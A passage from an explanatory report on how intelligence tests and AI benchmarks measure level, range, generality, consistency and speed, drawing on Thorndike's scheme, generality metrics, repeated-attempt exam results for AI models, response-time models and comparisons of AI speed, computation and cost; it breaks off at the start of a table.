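Area, the total over all levels, depends heavily on how many tasks each level contains. Thorndike and colleagues imagine 26,000 tasks spread over forty levels. Each of the five easiest levels has 100 tasks, and the number rises in steps to 2,000 at each of the five hardest. A person tries forty tasks at every level. He gets all forty right at each of the thirty easiest levels, then 38, 32, 24, 20, 10 and 4 at the next six, and none at the last four.

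To find the test-taker's area, the tester multiplies his share of successes at each level by the number of tasks at that level. The table compares this area with the one the same answers would give if every level had 650 tasks, also for a total of 26,000.

| Levels | Share he gets right | Tasks he can do, if hard tasks are more numerous | Tasks he can do, with 650 at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
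| 1–30 | 100% | 11,000 | 19,500 |
| 31–35 | 95%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 25% | 3,100 | 2,015 |
| 36 | 10% | 200 | 65 |
| 37–40 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 14,300 | 21,580 |

A scanned copy of the book has 14,200 for the first total, but the figures add up to 14,300. The same answers on the same test show that he can do either 55 or 83 percent of all the tasks, depending on how many tasks each level contains. His height is the same either way, because he still gets half of the tasks right at the thirty-fourth level.

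Thorndike and colleagues had started counting real tasks, and their one result so far was that harder levels contain more different tasks than easier ones. They found it difficult, perhaps impossible, to write five hundred different sentence-completion items at the easiest levels, but saw almost no limit to how many they could write at the hard levels. It is also easy to write many hard comprehension questions, since a writer can keep adding conditions about what happens to one thing if another fails to affect a third.

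For the four kinds of task in their own test, they guessed that level 40 on their difficulty scale had at least a hundred times as many tasks as level 20. For intellect in general, they guessed at least fifty times as many. A person whose height is 40 might then have ten, twenty or even two hundred times the area of someone whose height is 20. They thought this might explain why people regard the best intellect in a thousand as many times greater than the worst, even though the two differ much less in height.

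They had no count to support these numbers, and their own rule for telling tasks apart gives a reason to doubt them. There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers and 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers. But someone who can do one three-digit sum can usually do most of the others, so by that rule many of the 810,000 are the same task. As difficulty increases, the number of different tasks may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of questions a tester can write.

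### Capability, spread and generality

A tester can avoid counting how many tasks exist by using only the share solved at each level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) do this in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* for people, animals and AI systems, which they call agents. They plot the share of tasks an agent solves against task difficulty to get the agent's success curve, then reduce the curve to two numbers, capability and generality.

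Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves, and the integral runs from zero difficulty upwards. The man in Thorndike's example solves every task at thirty levels, the equivalent of 3.1 full levels across the next five, and the equivalent of 0.1 of a level beyond those, so his capability is 33.2 levels. His area is 21,580 tasks, which is 33.2 levels of 650 tasks each. If all levels are the same size, capability is therefore Thorndike's area divided by the number of tasks per level.

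Capability therefore requires no count of tasks, but it does require a difficulty scale with meaningful distances. If a tester relabelled the hardest ten levels as twenty, an agent that can solve tasks there would gain capability without solving anything new. A better count of the tasks would settle how much each level should contribute to Thorndike's area, whereas the difficulty scale determines how much each level contributes to capability.

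Two agents can have the same capability even if one solves all the easy tasks and nothing else while the other solves a scattering of easy and hard ones. To tell them apart, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate a quantity M that gives more weight to successes on harder tasks, and use it to find the spread, S:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is the inverse of spread:

Γ = 1 / S

If an agent solves every task up to difficulty Ψ and none beyond it, M is Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If some of its successes move from easier tasks to harder ones, M rises while Ψ stays the same, so the spread grows and generality falls. For the man in Thorndike's example, M is 552.6 and the spread is √(1105.2 − 1102.24), or about 1.7 levels, which gives a generality of 0.58. When a success curve has the shape of a cumulative normal distribution, the spread equals that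 distribution's standard deviation, so it measures how gradually success falls as difficulty increases around the agent's height.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the idea with two agents, called C and D here, that each take six tasks of four questions. C answers three questions correctly in each of three tasks and two in each of the other three. D answers all four correctly in each of three tasks, three in a fourth task, and none in the last two. Both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly, an average of 0.625.

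By the new measure, D is the more general agent. It answers the easy questions reliably and then drops off sharply, while C is about equally patchy on easy, medium and hard questions and fails every question from one of the four subject areas. C can look more general because it gets something right in every task and its scores vary much less than D's (a variance of 0.016 against 0.203). But the variance depends on how the tester groups the questions into tasks, and it ignores how difficult they are.

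Suppose two of the six tasks are easy, two are medium and two are hard, and each level is one unit wide. C solves 62.5 percent of the questions at every level. D solves all the easy ones, 87.5 percent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Both have a capability of 1.875, but C's spread is 1.45 and D's is 0.33. C's generality is therefore 0.69 and D's is 3.0.

These values change with the unit of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1. An agent that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1, one whose success is unrelated to difficulty gets 0, and one that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it gets 1. C would get 0 and D nearly 1.

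*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that any sound evaluation of AI needs this information. If two models have the same average, but one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, the average cannot predict how either will do on an easier or harder set. That is right, but the paper uses "generality" for two different things. It first defines generality as a model's average performance over all tasks, on which C and D tie, and later as the inverse of spread, on which D scores more than four times as high. Its formula for spread also differs from the original. It gives an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 a larger spread than one perfect up to difficulty 2, although both curves drop equally sharply.

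### How generality differs from range

Range is an amount measured at one level of difficulty, whereas generality describes the shape of the whole success curve. An agent can have infinite generality and very little range. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 with one that solves everything up to difficulty 2. Both have infinite generality, but the first also solves every task between difficulties 2 and 5.

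An agent can lose generality by learning to do more. Suppose the weaker of those two agents learns to solve half of the tasks between difficulty 2 and difficulty 3 and forgets nothing. Its range at those difficulties rises from zero to half, and its capability rises from 2 to 2.5. But its spread also rises, from 0 to 0.5, so its generality falls from infinity to 2. Anyone who takes "generality" to mean how much the system can do would mistake this improvement for a decline.

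Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that a pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, because it would fail on many easy problems. These failures would lower its success curve at every level of difficulty. Measuring generality can reveal such a gap only if the test covers it, so on a test made up entirely of even numbers, the second calculator would look as general as the first.

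Generality also depends on the variety of subjects. If the tasks at each level come from fifty subjects, an agent that knows only one of them will have a low, flat curve and poor generality, but if they all come from chess, a chess program may have excellent generality. An agent's generality score is therefore meaningful only for a particular collection of tasks and measure of difficulty.

### Range and consistency

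An agent may solve 70 percent of the tasks at a level in two ways. One AI system always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 and never solves the remaining 30. Another has a 70 percent chance of solving each of the 100 tasks every time it tries. With a single attempt at each task, both average 70, and their success curves look the same.

Repeated attempts can distinguish a steady system, which always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, from an erratic one, which has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If a task counts only when the system solves it five times in a row, the steady system still has 70 tasks, but the erratic one has about 17, since 0.7 to the fifth power is about 0.168. If one success in five attempts is enough, the steady system still has 70, but the erratic one has nearly all 100. The steady system therefore has a limited range and perfect consistency, while the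 erratic system's range depends on how often the tester requires it to succeed.

Thorndike and colleagues marked each task on their grid as one the person could or could not do, so the grid can't show that a person does a task seven times out of ten. A tester can't easily give people the same question repeatedly, because they remember it, but can do so with an AI system that starts afresh each time. Most real systems fall between the steady system and the erratic one, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

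### Humanity's First Exam

Range and consistency both affect the results of a test that Google researchers published in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the names, the order of clauses or the picture layout, but supposedly keep the same logic and difficulty.

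Each model tried every question six times. From those tries, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries picked at random would all be right, and the chance that at least one would be. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, the chance that all four tries are right is one in three. Their strictest score is the chance of passing a whole family, which requires four correct tries at each of its four questions, or sixteen in all. The table gives results for four of the models.

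| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points on whole families. Kelly and colleagues report that, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on whole families comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions with mixed results. This report counts the first half as a lack of range and the second as a lack of consistency.

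Models differ greatly in how consistently they answer the same question. For GPT-6 Luna, the chance of at least one success in four is 24.5 points higher than the chance of four successes, so it is often inconsistent. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the difference is only 0.4 points, so it either solves a question nearly every time or fails it nearly every time. It fails 2 percent of the questions, or about eleven. These are spread over about ten families, which lowers its family score to 92.4 percent. If all eleven had been in three families, the score would have been about 98 percent.

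Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail easy tasks for lack of underlying capability, because every model solves at least one question in nearly every family at least once. They treat the four questions in a family as one task. By Thorndike's rule, if a model always solves three of them and never solves the fourth, the fourth is a different task for that model, and the failure is a gap in its range.

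The results mostly support Thorndike's rule. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicts failing the others. If the questions were all one task, a model that failed one would tend to fail the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 80.5 percent of families, and it would have passed 77.4 percent if its results on the four questions in each family had been unrelated.

Different models also often fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models fail the same variant. The 18 models together get it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and get the other three wrong only 11 times in total. Human reviewers had checked that all four had the same logic and a clear answer. Some detail that seemed irrelevant to the person who wrote the variant changes the task for the models, as the real Tom sitting in the room did.

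The exam probably makes such gaps look more common than they are, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries. But 16 of the 18 models came out after question collection ended, so the researchers did not choose the questions to catch those models in particular.

The family scores also don't show that people are more consistent. Four people tried each original question once, using only pen and paper, and got 90.8 percent right, but nobody tried the variants or repeated a question. A person with a 90.8 percent chance on each try, and random errors, would get sixteen right in a row only about 21 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 has almost the same average but passes 63 percent of families, because its failures are concentrated in the same questions.

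The exam comes close to measuring range at a single level, at least on a human scale of difficulty, because people find all the questions easy, but the questions vary a great deal in difficulty for models. On average, the 18 models correctly answered 98 percent of the original questions on mathematics and following rules, and 83 percent of those on reading images. People did better on images than on mathematics and rules, by 84 percent to 76 percent, in the larger pool of questions that the researchers first tried out on them. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right.

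### Labels for breadth

Several researchers have proposed labels for how many kinds of work an AI system can handle. In the best-known proposal, from 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what human minds can do. They graded systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them as defining performance as the "depth" of a system's capabilities compared with people on a given task, and generality as the "breadth" of those capabilities, the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

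Morris and colleagues' scheme resembles Thorndike's height and range, with human percentiles in place of a difficulty scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise its performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. An "emerging" system is comparable to an unskilled person, a "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues had only two labels for breadth, narrow and general. They rated AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a narrow virtuoso, and the chatbots of the time as emerging general systems.

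Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wanted more than two grades, because a system may be somewhat general, and proposed six.

| Grade | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought |
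| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains |

AlphaGo gets G.1. ChatGPT-3.5 gets G.3 because it can find information, give advice and translate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools also gets G.3.

The grades give a quick idea of what a system is for, which may be enough for a regulator deciding what kind of oversight it needs. But they reflect variety more than range, and they are too coarse for measurement because a system needs only to work "successfully" in several domains to earn G.3, with no stated difficulty or success rate. A chatbot that translates simple sentences and one that translates poetry could get the same grade.

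It is also unclear how to count domains. G.4 requires most of them, but a tester could treat mathematics as one domain or divide it into algebra, geometry and statistics. Dividing it would make a system that is good at mathematics seem to have a wider range. The fourteen sums raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of the mental abilities an AGI would have to match.

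## How speed is measured

The total time someone spends on a test, however exactly it is recorded, is a poor measure of their speed because it includes time spent on failed and skipped tasks, as Thorndike and colleagues complained. Suppose A and B each take ten minutes over the same twenty problems and each get twelve right. A spends nine minutes on the twelve successes and one minute on the other eight problems, while B spends six minutes on the successes and four on the failures. A correct answer therefore takes A 45 seconds on average and B only 30.

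Computers can record the time of every answer, so testers can now easily time successes and failures separately. These times still don't show for certain who is faster, because people choose how carefully to work. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* notes that a slow answer may come from slow thinking or from caution, and that a quick correct answer may be a lucky guess.

### Power tests and time-limit tests

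The score on a power test doesn't depend on time, whereas the score on a time-limit test depends partly on how much people finish. Almost every real test has some time limit, so testers need a rule for deciding when the limit is long enough to treat the test as unspeeded. Under one rule at Educational Testing Service, a test counts as unspeeded if everyone gets through at least three quarters of the questions and at least 80 percent of people reach the last one, so up to a fifth of test-takers can run out of time before reaching it.

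A more direct check is to vary the time per question and see whether scores change. In one experiment with the SAT, an American college admissions test, some students had 30 minutes for 35 questions, or 51 seconds each, and others had 30 minutes for 23 questions, or 78 seconds each. The extra time made little or no difference, so the usual pace was already close to that of a power test. By contrast, when Wilhelm and Schulze gave people two and a half times as long on a set of reasoning tasks, the average number of correct answers rose by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with the longer limit would outscore more than 90 percent of those with the shorter one.

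In 1945 Davidson and Carroll measured performance with and without a time limit in a single sitting. Students marked their answers with one coloured pencil until a set time, then switched to another colour and worked until they finished. The testers could then count each student's correct answers at the switch and at the end, and they also recorded when each student finished. Finishing time was the weakest of the three measures because, as *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* observes, it depends on both how fast a student works and when the student decides to stop.

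### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People who work faster usually make more mistakes. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration of this in choice tasks to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer or shorter. When he grouped their answers by the time taken, he found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. Later researchers have found the same trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

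Heitz illustrates it with a simulated experiment that has three deadlines, which can represent one person working at three speeds. The last two columns of the table are calculated for someone who answers exactly at each deadline and starts the next question immediately.

| Deadline | Accuracy | Right answers per second | Right minus wrong answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 milliseconds | 50% | 2.22 | 0 |
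| 325 milliseconds | 70% | 2.15 | 1.23 |
| 425 milliseconds | 90% | 2.12 | 1.88 |

The person's ability is the same in every row. A tester who saw only the first row would think this person was quick but unable to do the task, since guessing between two answers gets half right, while one who saw only the last row would think the person was slower and very accurate. If one test-taker averages 325 milliseconds with 70 percent correct and another averages 425 milliseconds with 90 percent correct, they may differ only in how cautious they are. Counting correct answers per second doesn't solve the problem, because blind guessing scores highest on that measure.

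People shift along such a curve with little prompting. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* describes an experiment in which several hundred military trainees made simple choices on a computer and received feedback on either their accuracy or their response time. With feedback on accuracy, they got 98 percent right and took roughly 700 milliseconds per answer. With feedback on time, they got 90 percent right and took roughly 500. Test-takers are usually told to be as fast and accurate as possible, which leaves the balance up to them. Heitz quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who considered that instruction a problem with no solution.

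The leading explanation is that people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. Suppose someone compares two lines by glancing at them repeatedly, and each glance has a 60 percent chance of favouring the correct line. They answer as soon as one line is ahead by a set number of glances.

| Lead required | Average number of glances | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 8.1 | 77% |
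| 5 | 19.2 | 88% |

Demanding a bigger lead gives chance errors more time to cancel out, though the quality of each glance stays the same. Models of this kind have separate numbers for how fast evidence builds up, how much evidence the person demands, and how long it takes to see the question and press the key. Separating these can change how we interpret a slow time. For example, older adults take longer than younger ones to decide whether a string of letters is a word. When Ratcliff and colleagues fitted such a model to both groups' answers, they found that the older adults demanded more evidence and took longer over the steps outside the decision, but their evidence built up no more slowly.

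To see the whole trade-off, a tester can measure a person's accuracy at several speeds and fit a curve such as this one:

p(t) = g + (A − g)(1 − exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the chance of a correct answer after time t, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. Until time t₀, the person can only guess. After that, accuracy climbs towards a ceiling, A, at a rate set by r. Suppose two people have the same ceiling of 95 percent on a two-choice task and both start to do better than chance after 0.2 seconds, but r is 10 for one and 5 for the other. At 0.3 seconds, they score 78 and 68 percent. At one second, they score 95 and 94 percent, so a test with that deadline would hardly distinguish them.

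Some real groups differ in just this way. Heitz and Engle asked people to name the middle letter of strings such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. High and low scorers on a memory test started at about the same chance level and seemed to reach the same ceiling on the difficult strings, but accuracy rose faster for the high scorers, which is a difference in speed. When people had to rotate shapes in their minds, Lohman found a difference in the ceiling, which is what a power test measures. The ceiling was lower for people with low ability, especially on complex shapes, so more time would not have closed the gap.

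The curves of two people can also cross. Tijmstra and Bolsinova plot curves for three fictional test-takers whose ranking changes with how fast they have to work, and conclude that a test always measures ability at some speed. This affects how testers should treat questions that people never reach. Fifth-graders who took a German reading test did not reach 10.5 percent of the questions. Suppose a pupil reaches 30 of 40 questions and gets 24 right. The score is 80 percent if the tester ignores the last ten questions and 60 percent if the tester counts them as wrong. Tijmstra and Bolsinova argue that ignoring them makes the score too high, because the pupil worked more slowly than the test required and would probably have made more mistakes at the required speed.

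### Deadlines during and after the test

A deadline for each question puts everyone under the same time pressure, and several deadlines give several points on each person's curve. Wright and Dennis tried this with short puzzles such as "Tom is taller than Fred, Fred is shorter than Mike, who's shortest", allowing two, three, four or five seconds. They treated a shorter deadline as another thing that made a puzzle harder, like more awkward wording, and their statistical model fitted the answers well.

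Testing everyone at four deadlines takes much longer than testing them once, and scores under a severe deadline may partly reflect how people cope with stress. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) lists other possible effects of time pressure on intelligence tests, including more guessing, lower motivation and a smaller gap between strong and weak test-takers, though it calls many of them speculative. According to *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* (2023), the number of correct answers under a deadline reflects the rate at which a person solves problems, not ability in the classical sense.

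One reasoning test allowed 120 seconds per question and gave a warning ten seconds before time ran out. This generous deadline kept people from losing half the test by getting stuck on one problem, and it made skill at pacing oneself matter less.

Testers can also apply deadlines after a test is finished. Everyone gets plenty of time, and a computer records when they give each answer. A correct answer after 2.4 seconds earns no credit under a deadline of one or two seconds and full credit under a deadline of three. A single sitting then yields a score for every deadline. *Self-administered Web-Based Tests of Executive Functioning and Perceptual Speed* (2022) used this method to adjust a test of matching figures. The paper version allowed 120 seconds for each set of 30 figures. Online, people completed every figure, and the recorded times showed that many would have scored close to the maximum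 at 120 seconds. The researchers therefore set the limit at 90 seconds, without testing anyone again.

Partchev, De Boeck and Steyer applied seven such deadlines to the answers from a verbal analogies test that had allowed three minutes per question. The tightest deadline for each question was the time by which the fastest 30 percent of its answers had come in. When they gave credit only for correct answers within the deadline, the same set of answers produced scores that mostly reflected speed under a tight deadline and mostly reflected accuracy with ample time under a loose one.

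*Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* also looked only at questions that people had answered in time, and found that tighter deadlines did not make these any harder. The paper takes this as evidence against Wright and Dennis's idea that time pressure is just another source of difficulty. The evidence is fairly weak, because the deadlines were imposed afterwards and nobody in the study was under pressure. A person who took 2.4 seconds might have answered in 1.8 if they had needed to, perhaps wrongly. The results therefore show how fast people chose to work rather than how well they work when hurried.

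### Scoring rules that reward fast answers

Another remedy is to tell people exactly what speed is worth. In Buzztime, a trivia game played in American bars, a correct answer earns more points the sooner a player gives it, and a wrong answer costs points. Maris and van der Maas devised a similar rule for a chess test:

score = (2X − 1)(d − T)

X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the time limit, and T is the time taken. A correct answer therefore adds one point for every second left on the clock, and a wrong answer subtracts the same amount. With a 20-second limit, an answer after five seconds adds 15 points if it is right and subtracts 15 if it is wrong.

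The penalty removes the benefit of fast guessing. An earlier version of the rule gave points for the time left after a correct answer but had no penalty for a wrong one. Someone who guessed blindly among four options after one second would have gained an average of 4.75 points per question under that version, but loses an average of 9.5 under the new rule.

An honest test-taker still has to decide when to stop thinking. Suppose a player has a 60 percent chance of being right after five seconds, 90 percent after ten, and 95 percent after fifteen. The average gain is 3 points for answering at five seconds, 8 at ten and 4.5 at fifteen, so ten seconds is the best of the three. The rule's main advantage over a vague instruction is that it gives everyone who understands it the same reason to settle on a particular balance between speed and accuracy. But the total still mixes the two, using weights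 that the tester has stated but also chosen. A longer limit of 60 seconds, for example, would favour slower, more careful play.

Scoring people with points changes their behaviour as well as measuring it. Fitts gave people one point for every fast correct answer and took one away for every slow wrong one. To encourage speed, he took away half a point for a slow correct answer and a tenth for a fast wrong one. To encourage accuracy, he swapped these two penalties. According to Heitz, the scheme shifted people's speed and accuracy even without spoken instructions.

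Some intelligence tests for children add bonus points for quick correct answers. *Factorial Validity of the German KABC-II at Ages 7 to 12* (2023) examined one such test in a group of children at a clinic. Statistical models of the abilities behind the scores fitted better without the bonus points, which suggests that the points added something the test was not designed to measure. Because the effect was small, the study concludes that testers need not abandon the standard scoring.

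### A joint model of ability and speed

Instead of combining speed and accuracy by rule, a tester can estimate them side by side. The most widely used method comes from van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, which appeared as a journal article in 2007. It has one equation for whether a person answers correctly and another for how long the answer takes:

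P = c + (1 − c) Φ(a(θ − b))

ln T = β − τ + ε

In the first equation, θ, b and a stand for ability, difficulty and steepness, as in the item response formula for height. The number c is the chance of guessing the answer correctly, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a is 1, c is 0.2 and the person's ability is one unit above the difficulty, then the chance of success is 0.87, since Φ(1) is 0.84.

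In the second equation, T is the time taken and ln is the natural logarithm. β (beta) is the amount of time the question requires, and τ (tau) is the person's speed. ε (epsilon) is random variation in the times, which follows a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose a question has a β of 4.09, the logarithm of 60. A person of average speed, with τ at zero, typically takes 60 seconds to answer it, and a person whose τ is 0.69 takes 30. If another question typically takes the average person 20 seconds, it takes the faster person 10. A person's speed therefore changes their typical time on every question by the same factor, which lets a tester compare people who answered different questions.

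A third part of the model describes the correlation, ρ (rho), between ability (θ) and speed (τ) in the population. If ρ is 0.5, someone one standard deviation faster than average has an expected ability half a standard deviation above average, before anyone marks their answers. Response times can therefore make estimates of ability more precise. But they also make a candidate's estimate depend partly on how speed relates to ability in other people, which would be hard to justify to someone who narrowly failed.

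A positive ρ is compatible with the speed-accuracy trade-off. The people who know the subject best can be both faster and more accurate than the rest, even though each person may lose accuracy by hurrying. Van der Linden complains that earlier models confused these differences between people with the trade-off within each person, for example by building the trade-off into the equation for a person who works at one steady speed.

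Raw times can make able people look slow even when ability and speed are unrelated. Van der Linden describes a computerised test that gave harder questions to people who were doing well. Ability and speed (τ) were uncorrelated, yet the more able people spent substantially longer on the test because they received more of the harder questions, which tended to take more time. The correlation between a question's difficulty and the time it demanded was 0.65.

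But the model does not fully resolve Thorndike's complaint. It gives each person one speed for successes and failures alike, and it assumes that once ability and speed are known, the time spent on a question gives no further information about whether the answer was right. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* reports that later studies have found violations of this assumption. For example, a lapse of attention can make an answer both slow and wrong.

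The model also cannot recover a person's whole trade-off curve from one sitting, because it assumes that people keep the same pace throughout and measures them at that pace. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, call its results "effective" ability and speed because nobody knows how each person chose to balance the two. If the same person worked more carefully, their effective ability would be higher and their effective speed lower.

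### Persistence

How long people keep trying before they give up also affects their results. If two equally fast and equally able people each need three minutes to solve a problem, and one gives up after two, only the other solves it. The British psychologists W. D. Furneaux, in the 1950s, and P. O. White, in the 1970s, wanted to separate persistence from speed and accuracy. An ordinary time-limit score mixes all three with the choice of which problems to attempt.

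Persistence can have a large effect on test scores. In *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024) gave 300 people Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Differences in how much time people chose to spend on the hard problems explained about 42 percent of the variation in scores. Cheyette and Piantadosi then estimated how people would differ if they all spent the same time. Depending on how they defined ability, the ordinary test captured between 3 and 48 percent of those differences. Even the higher figure means that scores on a supposed measure of reasoning depended heavily on how people spent their time.

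Removing the time limit does not fix this, because people can still leave whenever they like. Lee and Ying tried to correct for it with a model that gives each person two times for every problem: the time they would need to solve it and the time after which they would give up. If someone solves a problem in two minutes, the first time is two minutes. If they give a wrong answer after two minutes, they may have needed longer, or they might never have solved it. The model weights these possibilities using the person's ability and the problem's difficulty.

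This method can distinguish people who ran out of time from people who could not do the work, provided that its assumptions hold. It assumes that nobody guesses, and that when people give up is unrelated to how long the solution would have taken them. The second assumption seems doubtful, since people often stop because they can see that a problem will take too long.

### What speed means for an AI system

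Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, object to giving language models IQ tests, partly because the tests depend on processing speed, which "has no clear meaning for models". The objection has some merit. A language model, unlike a person's brain, can be moved to different hardware. It is a large collection of learned numbers, and running the same numbers on better chips makes it faster without changing what it has learned.

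Yet Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault add that models, as people usually run them, are effectively superhuman at processing speed, so the two writers evidently have some meaning of "speed" in mind. But the word can refer to several quantities that testers never have to separate when the test-taker is human.

Companies often advertise a model's speed in tokens (short pieces of text) per second. This rate is a poor measure of how soon the work will be done. Suppose one system writes 100 tokens per second and needs 30,000 tokens to solve a problem, while another writes 50 per second and needs 6,000 to solve the same problem. The first takes five minutes and the second takes two. On longer jobs, a system may also have to wait for other programs to run, which adds time without adding tokens.

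The time taken to finish a task correctly is the measure closest to Thorndike's definition of speed. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations the system performs during the task, and money is what the user pays for them. Running several copies at once completes more tasks per hour, even if each task takes as long as before. This table shows how four changes affect these quantities when everything else stays the same.

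| Change | Tokens per second, per copy | Time per task | Computation per task | Price per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that run twice as fast | Doubles | Falls | Same | Same | Rises |
| Provider halves its price per token | Same | Same | Same | Halves | Same |
| Ten copies work on separate tasks | Same | Same | Same | Same | Ten times as many |
| Model needs half as many tokens | Same | Falls | Falls | Halves | Rises |

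Only the last change involves the model itself. To compare the models themselves, a tester should therefore count the tokens or the computation that each needs for a correct answer. Tokens are easier to count, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Someone waiting for the answer cares about time instead, which is also a clear measure once the tester names the model, the hardware and the settings. Measurements of human speed need stated conditions too, since the trainees' response times in the feedback experiment changed by 200 milliseconds when the feedback changed.

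Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault suggest comparing models with people who have a time limit. They think it unreasonable to give the person unlimited time, because a model has a limited amount of computation and can keep track of only so much text. Ideally, each person would try the same task under many time limits, which would give their chance of success for every combination of task and time. But people remember tasks, so in practice testers record how long each person takes to finish.

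They also wonder whether every model performs like some person with some time limit. If so, a tester could describe a model as equal to, say, a good programmer with forty minutes. They admit this may not hold for all models or tasks. A model that proves a hard theorem but fails to count objects in a picture would match no person at any time limit.

### Scores at several budgets

Many AI systems can also trade speed for accuracy, because users can let them write out more reasoning or make more attempts before answering. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, published results for an early version of OpenAI's o3 at two settings. It solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles with six attempts at each and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The second setting used about 172 times as much computation but took only about eleven times as long, 13.8 minutes per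 puzzle instead of 1.3, presumably because many of the attempts ran side by side. The more accurate setting therefore looks much slower if a tester measures speed by computation instead of minutes.

The time allowed can determine whether AI agents or humans score higher. METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster, and scored each solution on its quality. The total time for each task could be split over several attempts, and the best one counted. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

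The agents' and experts' curves crossed, like those of Tijmstra and Bolsinova's fictional test-takers. An evaluation at two hours alone would have shown the agents to be far better, and one at 32 hours alone would have shown them to be far worse. The crossing point is now out of date, because METR's time horizons for the best systems have since grown to about a working week. But those horizons don't replace the comparison, because they don't show how each side performs with the same number of hours.

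Two organisations that test AI models publish speed or cost alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis lists a model's tokens per second, the delay before its answer begins and its price, next to its score on a collection of benchmarks. It also reports the cost of running the whole collection, so readers can spot models that are fast or cheap per token but use a great many tokens. ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task. Cost covers everything the system did to reach an answer, but a price cut can move a system along the chart without any change in what it does.

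Thorndike's problem with skipped tasks also affects human results for the same puzzles. People who tried the second version of ARC-AGI solved 66 percent of the puzzles they attempted, with an attempt defined as looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds. They had a fixed amount of time, earned money for correct answers and lost nothing for wrong ones. As Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault point out, this gave them a strong reason to skip whatever looked difficult, so the 66 percent applies mainly to puzzles that looked easy.

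## How one score mixes the three

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, ten at each of four levels of difficulty, and each correct answer earns one point. P solves every task at levels 1 and 2 and none at levels 3 and 4. Q solves half of the tasks at every level. R could solve all 40 but works slowly and finishes only 20 before time runs out. All three score 50 percent.

This table shows how many tasks each gets right at each level if the tasks run from easiest to hardest.

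| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
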